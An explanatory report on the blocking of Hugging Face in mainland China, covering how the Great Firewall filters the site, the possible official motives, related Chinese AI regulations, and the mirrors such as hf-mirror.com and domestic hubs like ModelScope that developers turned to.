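# The blocking of Hugging Face in mainland China and the mirrors and model hubs that Chinese developers turned to

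## Hugging Face and China's internet controls before the block

Hugging Face is a New York company that runs the largest public website for sharing AI models and datasets. Since about September 2023, people in mainland China have been unable to reach the site, huggingface.co, over an ordinary internet connection, and the Chinese government has given no public reason. Developers there kept working with the models stored on Hugging Face, partly through copies of the site at other addresses and partly through similar Chinese websites. Chinese companies continued to publish models on Hugging Face for users abroad.

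Three French entrepreneurs founded Hugging Face in 2016 and named it after an emoji (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji*). In August 2023, weeks before the block, it raised $235 million at a valuation of $4.5 billion. Silicon Republic's *Tech giants pump $235m into AI start-up Hugging Face* (2023) lists Google, Amazon, Nvidia, AMD, Intel and IBM among the investors, several of them direct competitors. In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy the company for about $13 billion.

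### What a model hub holds

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training produces. Open weights are weights that developers publish as files anyone can download and run. A model hub is a website that stores such files and lets people and programs download them.

Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes a site that hosts models, datasets and "Spaces". The datasets are collections of text, images or sound that developers use to train and test their systems. Spaces are small web applications that let visitors try a model in the browser without installing anything. The models and datasets are stored in Git repositories, folders that record every earlier version of their files. The hub now has more than 3 million models, 1 million datasets and 2 million Spaces. In 2023 it had over 200,000 models and more than a million downloads a day, according to *Hugging Face Blocked!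 “Self-Castrating” China’s ML Development + Jordan at APEC*, by L-Squared, an anonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk.

Developers can depend on Hugging Face without opening its website. The company publishes Transformers, a free programming library for loading and running models. Programmers load a model by calling a function named from_pretrained. According to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, the function accepts weights from either the hub or a folder on the programmer's own machine. A single-line example in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* names "meta-llama/Llama-2-7b-hf", a language model from Meta. The library fetches that model's files from the hub, uses a configuration file to identify the type of model, and builds it. The line contains no web address, so people who copy it from a tutorial or a research project often do not notice that their program now depends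 on huggingface.co. If their network cannot reach the site, the program stops at that line.

Downloading a model in advance does not always make it usable offline. In *Load a cached custom model in offline mode*, a post on Hugging Face's forum, a user describes saving a model, disconnecting, and switching on the library's offline setting. The program still tried to send a request, and it hung. The model came with custom code, so the problem may be limited to such models.

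### Hugging Face's approach to China

The company openly courted Chinese developers. It registered an account on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, in November 2022 and launched a Chinese-language blog in April 2023, for which volunteers translated articles and whole courses. L-Squared reports that the company also had a head of China operations, who gave a talk in July 2023 at a major Shanghai AI conference that the government sponsored.

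Hugging Face's *Introducing HuggingFace blog for Chinese speakers* describes the company's ties with Chinese developers. The company had held a meetup in Beijing, run a hackathon with the firm Baixing AI, and worked with PaddlePaddle, Baidu's framework for building neural networks, to make the two systems compatible. The announcement also praises Chinese language models such as ChatGLM and RWKV, and popular Spaces that Chinese developers had built. Although it is publicity and gives no count of Chinese users, it is good evidence that Chinese developers were publishing on the hub as well as downloading from it, and that the company was not hiding its presence from the Chinese authorities.

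### How the Great Firewall stops a connection

The Great Firewall is the popular name for the system that filters traffic between mainland China and the rest of the internet. Chinese authorities can order a website inside the country to delete a page, but they have no such power over a company abroad, so they interfere with the connection instead. Batke and Edelson describe the methods in *Censorship*. Machines called middleboxes do much of the filtering. Most of them sit beside the main cable and receive a copy of the traffic, so they cannot stop the original. They can only send forged messages, which usually arrive first because the middlebox is closer to the user than the foreign website.

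When someone in Xi'an types the name of a banned site, their computer sends a query to the domain name system (DNS) to find the site's numerical address. A middlebox on the network checks the name against a list and, if it finds a match, returns a false address. The computer accepts this address and ignores the true one that arrives a moment later. Researchers found in 2024 that this mechanism covered nearly 1.1 million domain names. Some countries send users to a page announcing the ban, but in China the false address usually leads somewhere unrelated, so the site looks broken.

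A user who obtains the right address by other means may still be blocked, because routers at the border do not forward traffic to numerical addresses on a separate list. This method requires few resources but is crude, since many unrelated websites can share one address.

If the address is not on that list either, the two computers open a connection and begin setting up encryption. The user's first message in this exchange normally includes the name of the requested site in readable form, in a field called server name indication (SNI), so that a server hosting many sites can select the right one. A middlebox reads the name and, if it matches a blocked site, sends both computers forged "reset" messages. Each message appears to come from the other computer and causes the recipient to close the connection. China was using this kind of filtering by 2019.

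Measurements from the summer of 2023 show the first and last of these methods working together. OONI, a project that measures internet censorship, found its own website blocked on several Chinese networks from 7 July. Lookups for ooni.org returned addresses belonging to Facebook, Twitter and a Taiwanese telecoms company. In one test, the correct answer came third, after two false ones. When the testing software used the correct addresses, forged resets cut the connection while encryption was being set up, so fixing the lookup alone would not have restored access.

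Batke and Edelson (2025), in *The Locknet*, cite repeated findings that between 3 and 25 percent of "sensitive" traffic gets past the system with no effort at evasion. Blocking can also vary by place. *A Wall Behind A Wall* documents a separate filter in Henan province that at times blocked ten times as many websites as the national one. The national system blocks only what is on its lists, so a site that offers a blocked site's files under an unlisted name will load normally until somebody adds it.

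### The GitHub precedent

Encryption hides individual pages from the filter but not the site's name, so censors must often either block a whole site or leave it alone. They faced this choice in January 2013 with GitHub, an American site where programmers store and share code.

GreatFire's *GitHub blocked in China* records the episode day by day. On 18 January the firewall began to reset connections to addresses that hosted individual projects, such as aoxu.github.com. The next day it extended the resets to github.com itself, but users could still reach the site by typing the https:// address. On 21 January the firewall returned false DNS answers for the entire site, and the block ended two days later.

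Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, had meanwhile protested on the social network Weibo that the block would cut Chinese programmers off from their colleagues abroad and make them less competitive, and that GitHub "has neither ideological nor anti-government content on it". His post was shared more than 70,000 times in 15 hours, according to South China Morning Post's *Blocking of coding site has Chinese programmers up in arms*. China was GitHub's fourth-largest source of visitors, according to The Next Web's *GitHub partially unblocked in China following public outcry from local developers* (2013).

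It is tempting to conclude that the protest worked, and Batke and Edelson write that Beijing "quickly backed down after public outcry". The timing fits. But the government did not explain the block, and at least one rival account of its end is available. GreatFire and The Next Web both point to a browser add-on for buying scarce holiday train tickets, which used files on GitHub and had become wildly popular. On the day the block began, the industry ministry ordered browser makers to remove such add-ons. If that was the cause, the censors may have lifted the block because the ticket problem had passed. (Thomas Yao, the founder of a similar Chinese site, had yet another explanation, and blamed bloggers who put politically sensitive material on GitHub.)

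Access to GitHub has been intermittent since then. L-Squared notes that it was unreachable without a VPN for part of October 2023 and back by the 18th. Batke and Edelson believe that GitHub still worries the authorities but matters too much to the economy for them to block it completely. A Chinese developer who lost access to Hugging Face in 2023 therefore had some reason to expect the interruption to be short.

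### Who can lawfully use a VPN

A virtual private network (VPN) encrypts a user's traffic and sends it to a server elsewhere, which passes it on. The firewall can read the address of that server but not the name of the site the user is visiting. The legality of a VPN in China depends largely on who supplies the line. A January 2017 ministry circular, translated in CBL's *China Internet Services Market Regulations*, prohibits building or leasing cross-border lines, including VPNs, without the regulator's approval. Telecoms companies that lease out international lines must keep records of the users and tell them that the lines are for internal use only. The ministry's spokesman said that July that foreign-trade and multinational firms could still rent lines from operators with international gateways (Wu, 2017, *New VPN Regulation Will Not Affect Lawful Users, MIIT Says*).

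In practice this favours people with an institution behind them. Batke and Edelson mention government-approved VPNs for some elite academics and businesspeople, and L-Squared expected researchers at companies and universities to keep their access to Hugging Face. Freelancers, hobbyists and beginners had fewer dependable options. Chinese app stores do not carry many VPN apps, and since November 2021 the firewall has also blocked traffic that looks fully encrypted, which some evasion tools use as a disguise. Using a VPN also carried personal risk. A programmer from Chengde, in Hebei province, said that police had taken more than 1.05 million yuan, three years' salary, over the use of a VPN to reach foreign websites while working. Ai's *War on VPNs* describes the alarm this caused among people in internet services and foreign trade.

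The pressure has since reached universities. China Digital Times' *【立此存照】“使用即违法”* (2026), a timeline drawn from one X account's posts, collects notices that treat VPN use as illegal whatever its purpose. In October 2026, a school of the Central University of Finance and Economics told students not to install proxy tools even if they could not find the academic literature they needed. Such notices do not ban the approved lines that some institutions rent, but they leave students without such a line worse off than in 2023.

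### The Interim Measures on generative AI

Until 2023, one argument for not blocking a technical site was Lee's point that it carried code and no politics. Generative AI weakened that argument, because a downloaded model can produce political text that its publisher never wrote. On 13 July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the regulator of online content, and six other bodies announced the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August.

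The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in AGORA's English text, apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface. They exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. The Measures therefore cover a start-up that builds a public chatbot on a downloaded model, but not a laboratory that experiments with the same model.

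Services covered by the rules must "uphold the Core Socialist Values". Article 4 forbids, among other things, content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, promotes ethnic hatred, or is "fake and harmful". Providers are responsible for content as its producers. When they discover illegal output, they must stop it, remove it, correct the model, for example by further training, and report the matter.

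Article 17 also requires providers to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities, but only for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which the Measures do not define. The April draft was stricter, requiring an assessment before any generative AI service opened to the public (Library of Congress, 2023).

Two further provisions affect foreign models. Article 7 requires providers to use data and foundation models, the large general models that others build on, from "lawful sources". Pi (2024), in *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance*, suggests that an official filing might serve as proof of lawful origin, and notes that the legal status of models trained abroad, such as Meta's widely used LLaMA, remained unclear. Under Article 20, if a service from outside the mainland breaks the rules, the CAC is to notify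 the relevant bodies, which may then take "technical measures and other necessary measures", a phrase broad enough to cover a block.

The Measures do not mention model hubs, so it is uncertain how they apply to them. Storing weights differs from generating content for the public. A chatbot running in a Space comes much closer to that, because anyone who opens the page can ask it questions. On a plain reading of the Measures' scope, the demos were the part of Hugging Face's site most likely to be covered.

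Article 6 encourages independent innovation in algorithms, frameworks, chips and software platforms, along with AI infrastructure, public platforms for training data, and the sharing of algorithm resources. It also calls for international exchange and cooperation, and it doesn't require developers to leave foreign hubs. L-Squared took the article to mean that the government wanted open-source infrastructure as long as it was Chinese, which goes further than the text. Developers already had a domestic hub, since Alibaba had opened ModelScope in November 2022, the same month Hugging Face registered on WeChat.

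## The 2023 block: dates, possible reasons and reactions

Hugging Face's site first stopped loading in China about a month after the company launched its Chinese-language blog. On 8 May 2023, a user of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, reported being unable to open it and asked what others thought. According to L-Squared, access returned soon afterwards but failed again by 12 September at the latest.

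### Two interruptions

The Zhihu report is weak evidence on its own because it describes one person's failed connection, but data from a measurement system called GFWeb supports it. Chiu (2024), who had early access to the data for the news site Rest of World, found that it dated the first block of huggingface.co to 7 May 2023, the day before the post.

*GFWeb* (Hoang, Dalek and colleagues, 2024) explains how the system tests websites using servers the researchers control on both sides of the firewall. A server abroad sends two packets to a server in China. The first asks to open a connection, and the second contains the name of the website under test, as a browser's message would. The receiving server is set never to answer, so any reset must come from a middlebox. The two servers never complete a connection, but the firewall reacts as if they had, probably because it has to cope with lost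 packets in heavy traffic. Each test therefore takes few resources. The system also runs tests from China outwards, because about 1,000 domains set off the filter for encrypted traffic only from that side.

Between February 2022 and September 2023, GFWeb tested 1.02 billion domain names. It found about 943,000 registered domains on the firewall's list for unencrypted web traffic and 55,000 on the list for encrypted traffic. It retests known censored domains daily but covers the rest in monthly rounds of about 600 million names. The block may therefore have begun before GFWeb detected it on 7 May, although the Zhihu post suggests that the gap was short.

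In the GFWeb paper, Hoang and colleagues list huggingface.co among several AI sites that the firewall began to censor around 11 April 2023, when the CAC released its draft rules on generative AI. The list also includes ChatGPT's address, but Chiu, using data from the same system, dates the ChatGPT block to 2 March. The April date is evidently only approximate for the sites listed, and 7 May is the better date for huggingface.co.

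It is harder to explain how the site could be working again soon after the firewall blocked it on 7 May. The authorities may have lifted the block and reimposed it in September, or they may have added the site to one list in May and to others later. The firewall keeps separate lists for DNS lookups, unencrypted web traffic and encrypted web traffic, and Hoang and colleagues found only about 7,100 domains on all three. Chiu does not say which filter blocked Hugging Face in May. If it was only the one for unencrypted traffic, the site would still have loaded for anyone who went straight to its https:// address. *Open-source AI firm Hugging Face confirms ‘regrettable accessibility issues’ in China* (Matsakis, 2023) reports that Chinese users had complained of connection problems on the company's forum since at least May, which is compatible with both explanations.

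The evidence for 12 September is firmer. On that day, Kevin Xu, who once led GitHub's global expansion strategy and now writes the newsletter Interconnected, posted on Twitter that Hugging Face was blocked. An engineer on Zhihu began recording the outage the same day.

Most English-language readers learned of the block five weeks later, which is why it is often dated to late 2023. L-Squared's article appeared on 18 October, and on 20 October Hugging Face confirmed the problem to Matsakis, writing for the news site Semafor. Chiu writes that the company identified the problem months after the block of 7 May. The engineer had contacted the company about the September outage by 19 September, about a month before its public statement.

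### Johnson7788 and the company's reply

The engineer, who posted as Johnson7788, worked on language-processing algorithms in Beijing. From 12 September to 8 October he wrote almost daily about trying to find out who had cut off the site and to restore access. After contacting Hugging Face and running network diagnostics, he concluded that the problem was on the Chinese side. He called the block "self-castration" and inferred that the CAC was responsible, though no agency had accepted responsibility.

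He phoned several government bodies, and each referred him elsewhere. On 30 September he emailed the national centre for cybersecurity emergencies to say that training models had become almost impossible. He also asked the chatbot on the government's services platform which department to contact, and it replied that the question was too profound.

His answer had about 1,000 upvotes when it disappeared in mid-October, L-Squared reports. Others in the thread complained that China had no equivalent site and doubted that Baidu's PaddlePaddle was good enough to replace Hugging Face. One wrote that the country would "inevitably be behind" in AI. By 20 October the whole thread had been deleted, according to Matsakis. The protest was much smaller than the one over GitHub in 2013.

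Chinese developers also lost access to Chinese models on Hugging Face. In *OSError*, an undated thread on the site, the user dafen reported that a model from the Chinese company Baichuan could still be downloaded on Wednesday but no longer could be. Another user had already tried a VPN without success.

A Hugging Face spokesperson called the problem "regrettable", praised the Chinese AI community, and told Matsakis that "there's not much we can do against government regulations for now". The spokesperson did not say which regulations, and the company may have known no more about the block than its users did.

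Some weeks later, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that the company had taken down several models that generated audio of Xi singing but left up models that did essentially the same with Joe Biden. A co-founder who removed one of the Xi models said that the licence terms of the underlying software ruled out "political purposes" and that Hugging Face's own terms forbade impersonation without consent. Both reasons apply equally to the Biden models. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that the company was trying not to offend Beijing, but there is no evidence that Chinese officials asked for the removals. Hugging Face may also have acted on complaints about some models and received none about others.

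### Possible reasons

The Chinese government has never explained the block, so every proposed reason is an inference from its timing or from what the site contains. One way to test these inferences is to compare similar sites that the firewall blocked with those it did not.

The best data on the block come from Berger and Shavitt's *Measuring DNS Censorship of Generative AI Platforms* (2024). In March and April 2024, they sent queries for 61 AI-related domains to 124,728 resolvers (servers that look up addresses for users) in mainland China. For huggingface.co, 98 percent of the answers were wrong and 1 percent were correct. They concluded that China was blocking 14 of the 61 domains, although most queries for five of those 14 had timed out, which they attributed to their own query system. None of the 61 was blocked in Hong Kong or Macao.

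China blocked ChatGPT but not Claude, its rival from the American company Anthropic. Among image generators, it blocked DreamStudio and OpenArt but not Midjourney. It also blocked Civitai, a site where people share image-generation models and probably the closest equivalent to Hugging Face on the list. These results cover only DNS, so they miss some blocks. Google's Bard chatbot, for example, passed the DNS test, but OONI's data showed that the firewall was blocking its IP address.

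#### The generative AI rules

According to L-Squared, the authorities probably objected to models and demos that did not comply with the Interim Measures. A doctoral student at the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences agreed, writing on Zhihu that Hugging Face had undoubtedly broken the rules and should have been disciplined sooner.

This explanation fits a September block, since the Measures had taken effect four weeks earlier, but not a May one, when they were still a draft. Officials could have acted in May on the concerns behind the draft, and they had blocked ChatGPT before the draft existed. But then those concerns, rather than the Measures, would explain the block. Non-compliance also does not explain why the firewall blocked DreamStudio but not Midjourney, since neither was designed to follow Chinese content rules.

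#### Objectionable datasets

Xu asked why China would block Hugging Face while tolerating GitHub, which is just as important to its programmers, and concluded that GitHub mostly hosts tools, while Hugging Face also hosts data, some of which contains information the government dislikes. Xu's example is truthful_qa, a set of questions and answers about common misconceptions. Users had downloaded it more than 3.7 million times. It includes a question about what language all Chinese people speak, and marks "All Chinese people speak Mandarin" as incorrect.

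The example is weak because the Chinese government itself recognises minority languages, and officials seem unlikely to have cut off a major technical site over this entry. The datasets surely include worse material, but Xu offers no evidence that anyone in government was looking at them. GitHub also differs less from Hugging Face than Xu suggests, since it hosts datasets too, as L-Squared points out. Most of the other AI sites that China blocked are chatbots and image generators, which do not distribute datasets. This wider pattern does not support Xu's argument, though Hugging Face could still have been a special case.

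#### Politically sensitive output

Apart from those that appeared to use ChatGPT's technology, most of the blocked AI sites in GFWeb's data were tools for making or editing images and video. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, told Chiu that the Communist Party seemed "quite sensitive to content-generation platforms not controlled by the regime". It might fear videos like the AI-altered one, widely shared abroad in 2023, in which Xi Jinping praised American society in fluent English. Ding did not expect blocks to stop developers, who could use VPNs. The purpose would be to make it harder for ordinary people to produce a video mocking the leadership.

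This explanation fits more of the evidence than the others. It covers both May and September, and it accounts for Civitai and the image generators, except Midjourney. It also suggests why GitHub was not blocked, since visitors there cannot type a request and receive a picture.

If the worry was visitors generating content, the obvious target was the demos in Spaces, which have their own address, hf.space. But according to a reply in *Hf.space has been blocked in China*, an undated thread on Hugging Face's forum, that address stayed reachable for a long time after the main site was blocked and had only recently stopped working on many networks. If so, the censors at first blocked the site where people would find the demos but left the demos themselves open. By the reply's own account, no formal measurement backs this up, so it is weak evidence for both the earlier access and the later block.

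#### Support for Chinese platforms

L-Squared suggests that steering developers towards Chinese platforms may have been a secondary aim. Hoang and colleagues treat the blocking of AI sites as an example of economic protectionism, noting that many Chinese AI services launched shortly after the new rules. Those services benefited, but the timing does not show that officials intended this. In GitHub's case, wanting a domestic alternative was evidently not enough to make the authorities block the foreign site. The government awarded a contract for a Chinese code repository to Gitee, GitHub's domestic competitor, in 2020, and GitHub was still mostly reachable three years later.

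#### How sites get onto the list

There may be no one consistent reason for the blocks. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center told Chiu that censors block the best-known sites with the heaviest traffic, then discover others over time and block them in batches. Daum thinks CAC officials usually decide on a batch, with some automation at lower levels. GFWeb's data show such batches. In March 2023, the month ChatGPT was blocked, the firewall also blocked dozens of alternative chatbots and sites using ChatGPT's technology. If the list grows this way, a site like Midjourney may have been left off because censors had not yet reached it, so its absence is weak evidence about policy. Hugging Face was a large, fast-growing site full of text and image generators, which would have made it an early candidate under almost any of these explanations.

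### Rules on blocked data and unfiled models

On 11 October 2023, while developers were still asking about the site, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released for public comment a draft standard that could restrict how companies used the site's contents. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023) applied to companies offering generative AI to the public in China. It would bar them from training on information blocked under China's cybersecurity laws, and from using a foundation model for research and development unless the model had been filed with the authorities.

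L-Squared interpreted the draft's ban on blocked information as covering every dataset on Hugging Face, and noted that almost none of the site's models had been filed. Under that interpretation, the draft would have made Hugging Face nearly useless to any company with a public chatbot, even one with a lawful VPN.

The filing rule did say roughly that, but the rule on data is less clear. It concerned information blocked "in accordance with" particular laws, and since the government has never acknowledged blocking Hugging Face, a company cannot know which law, if any, applies. The text also doesn't specify whether a harmless dataset counts as blocked information because one of the sites that hosts it is unreachable. Companies were plainly expected to use foreign data, since the draft elsewhere asked them to combine it with domestic data in reasonable proportions. It also allowed open-source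 datasets that came with a licence.

The final version, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), came out on 29 February 2024. It kept the ban on blocked information and widened it slightly, adding "regulations, and policy documents" to the laws under which information might be blocked. It also narrowed the filing rule, so that a company needed a filed model only if it was providing a service based on someone else's foundation model. A company could therefore download and experiment with an unfiled foreign model, but could not build a public service on it. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Baichuan were among the organisations that drafted the final text, which may help explain the change.

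The document is a technical standard, not a law, but companies that have to file a service are expected to assess themselves against it and submit the results. On 25 April 2025 the committee adopted a full national standard on the subject, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted standard Basic Requirements for Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The new standard drew on the 2024 document. In the introduction to CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, an English translation, Georgetown University researchers question whether the standard's stricter parts can be enforced while Chinese AI companies compete so hard and release models so quickly.

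### The block up to December 2026

Berger and Shavitt's figures from spring 2024 remain the most thorough published measurement of the block. Later evidence is thinner, partly because the firewall has obstructed OONI since July 2023. OONI relies on volunteers inside China to run its tests.

*AI is blocked two ways* (June 2026), by the censorship-data service Voidly, listed China among 16 countries blocking Hugging Face. Voidly has since put those figures under review because some of them relied on data it no longer accepts as proof of blocking. On 30 November 2026, Voidly's page *Is Hugging Face blocked in China?* showed that live checks of huggingface.co were paused and gave no verdict. An older, undated note on the page describes access from the mainland as "frequently unreliable" and domestic mirrors as widely used by developers there. Nobody has reported that the block has ended, but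 the last large measurement to confirm it is more than two and a half years old.

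## How developers kept access: mirrors and domestic hubs

Developers who could no longer open huggingface.co in September 2023 had two main alternatives to a VPN. They could keep using the same programs and model names through a mirror, a site at another address that passes on or stores copies of a hub's files. They could also look for the model on a domestic hub, a Chinese service with its own accounts, download software and collection of models.

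### hf-mirror.com

The mirror that appears most often in Chinese software and tutorials is hf-mirror.com, run by a programmer who goes by padeoe. The site gives no start date, but a saved copy of HF-Mirror's source code shows dates in the file names of two home-page images. The file name for the donation code contains 31 October 2023, and the one for the code to join a WeChat group contains 7 November. The site was therefore probably running within two months of the September block, and it may have started earlier.

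The home page describes the mirror as a public-interest project and includes an appeal for donations. It also has an advertisement for Qudongyun, which rents out computing power, so donations are probably not the mirror's only support, though the terms of the arrangement are not public.

### How a download passes through a mirror

Hugging Face's library builds the web address of each file from two parts. The first is the address of the hub, and the second is a path that names the model, the version and the file. A setting called HF_ENDPOINT replaces the first part. The instructions on HF-Mirror tell users to set it to the mirror's address before running their program. For GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, the download then works like this:

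1. The program calls from_pretrained as before. The library attaches the path /openai-community/gpt2/resolve/main/pytorch_model.bin to the mirror's address instead of the hub's.
2. The user's computer looks up hf-mirror.com and connects to it, which works as long as that name is not on the firewall's lists.
3. The mirror requests the same path from huggingface.co, over a connection that the firewall does not cut, and passes the answer back. Small files, such as the model's configuration, can arrive this way.
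4. For a large file, the hub usually answers with a redirect, an instruction to fetch the data from a separate storage server. The mirror can rewrite this instruction so that it leads back to the mirror, which then collects the file and passes it on. If the mirror forwards the redirect unchanged, the user's computer contacts the storage server itself, and the download fails if the firewall blocks that server.

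In Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download*, the record for each file includes a download location that need not be on the hub. A developer's notes, wener.me's *Hugging Face*, list one of the newer storage servers as open to direct connections from China. If that is right, a mirror can leave the heaviest traffic to Hugging Face and handle only the requests that would have gone to huggingface.co. But the note is a single undated line and may not hold for every Chinese network.

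The setting does not cover some datasets that come with their own download scripts. These scripts contain fixed addresses, which users have to edit by hand.

The mirror also depends on Hugging Face to keep HF_ENDPOINT working. In March 2024, padeoe reported in *huggingface-hub的几个bug的解决方案记录* that command-line uploads failed because part of the library was still written for huggingface.co, and that some older datasets would not download. Hugging Face had stopped promoting the setting after ending an experiment with private hubs, and padeoe feared that programmers unaware of the setting would gradually break it.

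Hugging Face fixed the upload fault within weeks. Wauplin (2024), in *Fix HF_ENDPOINT not handled correctly*, credited padeoe with a way to reproduce it by blocking a computer's access to huggingface.co and then trying to upload a file through hf-mirror.com. The company's developers knew about the mirror and repaired software it relied on, though this was not an endorsement. The episode also shows that people could use the mirror to send models out of China as well as bring them in.

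### Speed and the hfd tool

Model files are so large that a slow connection can make downloading them impractical. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 16 GB. Downloading it takes about 27 minutes at 10 MB/s but about 44 hours at 100 kB/s, and few connections last that long without a break.

The mirror's operator wrote a download script, hfd, that can fetch a file over several connections at once. Hugging Face's own command-line tool could not do this, according to padeoe in *Huggingface Model Downloader*. The script gets a list of the model's files from the mirror and then, by default, downloads five files at a time over four connections each. If the download breaks off, the user can resume it by running the same command again.

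In October 2024 padeoe posted a log of three GPT-2 files downloaded through the mirror at average speeds of 11, 25 and 33 MiB/s. At those speeds the 16 GB model would take between 8 and 23 minutes. Ordinary users may have had slower downloads, because the log is from the operator's own test and the largest file was only 669 MiB.

### Dependence on one volunteer

Other programmers built the mirror into their software. MindNLP, a language-processing library, uses hf-mirror.com unless the user chooses another source, according to its *Use mirror to download models and datasets*. Uni-Mol's toolkit for molecular models tries Hugging Face first and switches to the mirror if that fails, according to *Weights*. People who use such software may depend on a volunteer's server without having chosen it.

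An undated help page for pyVideoTrans, a video translation program that also uses the mirror by default, calls the mirror "increasingly unstable" and reports failed downloads, timeouts and a new limit on the number of requests. It first recommends downloading directly from Hugging Face through a VPN or proxy. For people who cannot do that, the developer put packaged copies of the models on GitHub.

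Sufy's *Huggingface 镜像站* is another free mirror, which works through the same setting and offers the same hfd script. Xget is free software for running a private relay for Hugging Face, GitHub, Civitai and many other sites. Its developer offers a public copy for trials only and advises people who need a dependable service to run their own.

An organisation with a lawful connection abroad can also download a model once and share it internally. Madduri's *P2P-Accelerated AI Model Downloads* describes doing this with Dragonfly, a file distribution system first built for use at Alibaba's scale. If 200 machines each download a 130 GB model, they pull 26 TB from the hub. With Dragonfly, one machine fetches the model and the others copy pieces from one another, so only about 130 GB comes from outside. This helps when the connection is slow or expensive, but it does not get past the firewall.

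### Gated models and access tokens

Some publishers require users to apply for permission before downloading a model, and a mirror can't bypass this requirement. HF-Mirror does not support logging in, which it says is to protect users' accounts. Users must apply on Hugging Face's own site and create an access token there, a string of characters that identifies their account to a program. They can then send the token to the mirror with their download request. Anyone without a VPN can't apply, because the application page is on the blocked site.

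A VPN did not guarantee Meta's approval to download Llama 3 either. In about April 2024, a user opened a discussion on the model's page titled "中国区的账号, 都会被拒绝?" ("Are accounts from the China region all refused?"), according to a Hugging Face activity feed. The title shows that some users suspected Meta of refusing Chinese accounts, but not that Meta refused them all. Such refusals would be a second barrier, on the American side, and would apply equally to someone who could connect directly.

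Tokens also create a security problem, because hfd sends a user's token to whichever address HF_ENDPOINT contains, including a mirror's. The documentation for hubdl, a download tool from August 2026, warns that a mirror can see the token and that users should treat mirrors as "trusted parties". There is no sign that padeoe has misused any tokens, but a read-only token exposes much less than one that can also change files.

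### What a checksum can prove

A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it almost certainly changes if even one byte of the file does. After a download, hubdl can calculate a file's checksum and compare it with the one in the hub's listing. The hfd script does not make this comparison.

The check catches accidental damage well but is much weaker against tampering, because with HF_ENDPOINT set, the listing also comes through the mirror. A dishonest operator, or someone who had broken into the server, could replace a model and supply a matching checksum. With some older weight formats, the replacement could run code on the user's computer when loaded.

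To check a file properly, a user therefore needs a checksum from a source other than the mirror. A colleague with a VPN could read it directly from Hugging Face. ModelScope also publishes checksums for most files, so when Hugging Face and ModelScope carry the same file, a user can compare the checksum of the mirror's copy with ModelScope's. Because the mirror and ModelScope are independent, a match is decent evidence that neither has altered the file.

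### The change of storage system

Hugging Face has since replaced its storage system for large files with Xet, which stores files in chunks. Programs that support Xet download files differently. According to Hugging Face's *Xet documentation*, a program first requests a temporary token from the hub, which also returns the address of a separate storage service. From then on, the program uses that service to find out where to fetch the chunks.

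This is harder for a mirror to handle than a redirect. HF_ENDPOINT sends the first request to the mirror, but the reply contains the address of a Hugging Face server. The mirror must either replace that address and relay the whole exchange, hide the fact that the file is in Xet so that the program uses the older download method, or leave the user's computer to reach Hugging Face's storage directly.

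Hugging Face's *Migrating the Hub from Git LFS to Xet* describes a bridge that serves Xet files to older programs through ordinary redirects. Since hfd requests files by their ordinary addresses, it should be able to use this bridge. Hugging Face's own library, by contrast, fully adopted Xet for file transfers in version 1.0, according to the company's *huggingface_hub v1.0*.

The servers have also changed names several times. A user in Germany whose workplace firewall allowed only huggingface.co started *Download via Xet*, a July 2026 thread on Hugging Face's forum. One reply traced the changes since 2024 and listed nine server names then in use, including separate ones for Europe. According to the reply, small files can download normally while a large one times out, because they come from different servers. A Chinese user of a mirror that had not adapted to Xet could have the same problem.

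HF-Mirror's instructions from mid-2025 do not mention Xet, and it is unclear which of these methods the site uses. In August 2026, hubdl's manual still gave hf-mirror.com as its example of a mirror, so the site was probably in use that summer. The example is only weak evidence of whether large downloads were working by December.

### ModelScope

Alibaba opened ModelScope in November 2022, ten months before the September block, so it cannot have created the hub in response. L-Squared reports that by the end of July 2023 ModelScope had over 1,000 models, 2 million developers and 45 million total downloads. Hugging Face was serving more than a million downloads a day, enough to reach 45 million in about six weeks.

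ModelScope has grown quickly since then. *中国正在赢模型，美国仍掌握“货架”* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Guancha, gives 70,000 models and 16 million users at the end of June 2025, and 170,000 models and 25 million users in March 2026. These are presumably ModelScope's own counts, and registered users are not necessarily active. The 2023 figure was for "developers", so the eightfold rise to 2025 is only approximate.

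By the same article's figures, ModelScope now has more users than Hugging Face, which has 18 million developers. But ModelScope held only about one model for every 15 on Hugging Face, which had between 2.4 and 3 million during 2026.

The block probably helped ModelScope grow by making the main alternative harder to reach, but it is impossible to tell from these totals how much. ModelScope already had 2 million developers before September 2023, and the boom in Chinese AI that followed would have enlarged any domestic hub. Hugging Face's collection grew about fifteenfold over the same period without a block driving users to it.

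Software defaults also sent people to ModelScope. Xinference, a program for running models, normally downloads from Hugging Face but switches to ModelScope when it detects that the computer's language is Simplified Chinese, according to Xinference's *Download Sources*. ModelScope's traffic would therefore have included users who never chose a download source.

### AI Studio, Gitee and the problem of ownership

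Baidu's AI Studio hosted models and projects much as Hugging Face did, but contributors had to use Baidu's PaddlePaddle framework. Most researchers worked in PyTorch or TensorFlow and would have had to convert their models first. L-Squared also found companies reluctant to contribute to a competitor's hub, which left gaps in both AI Studio and ModelScope.

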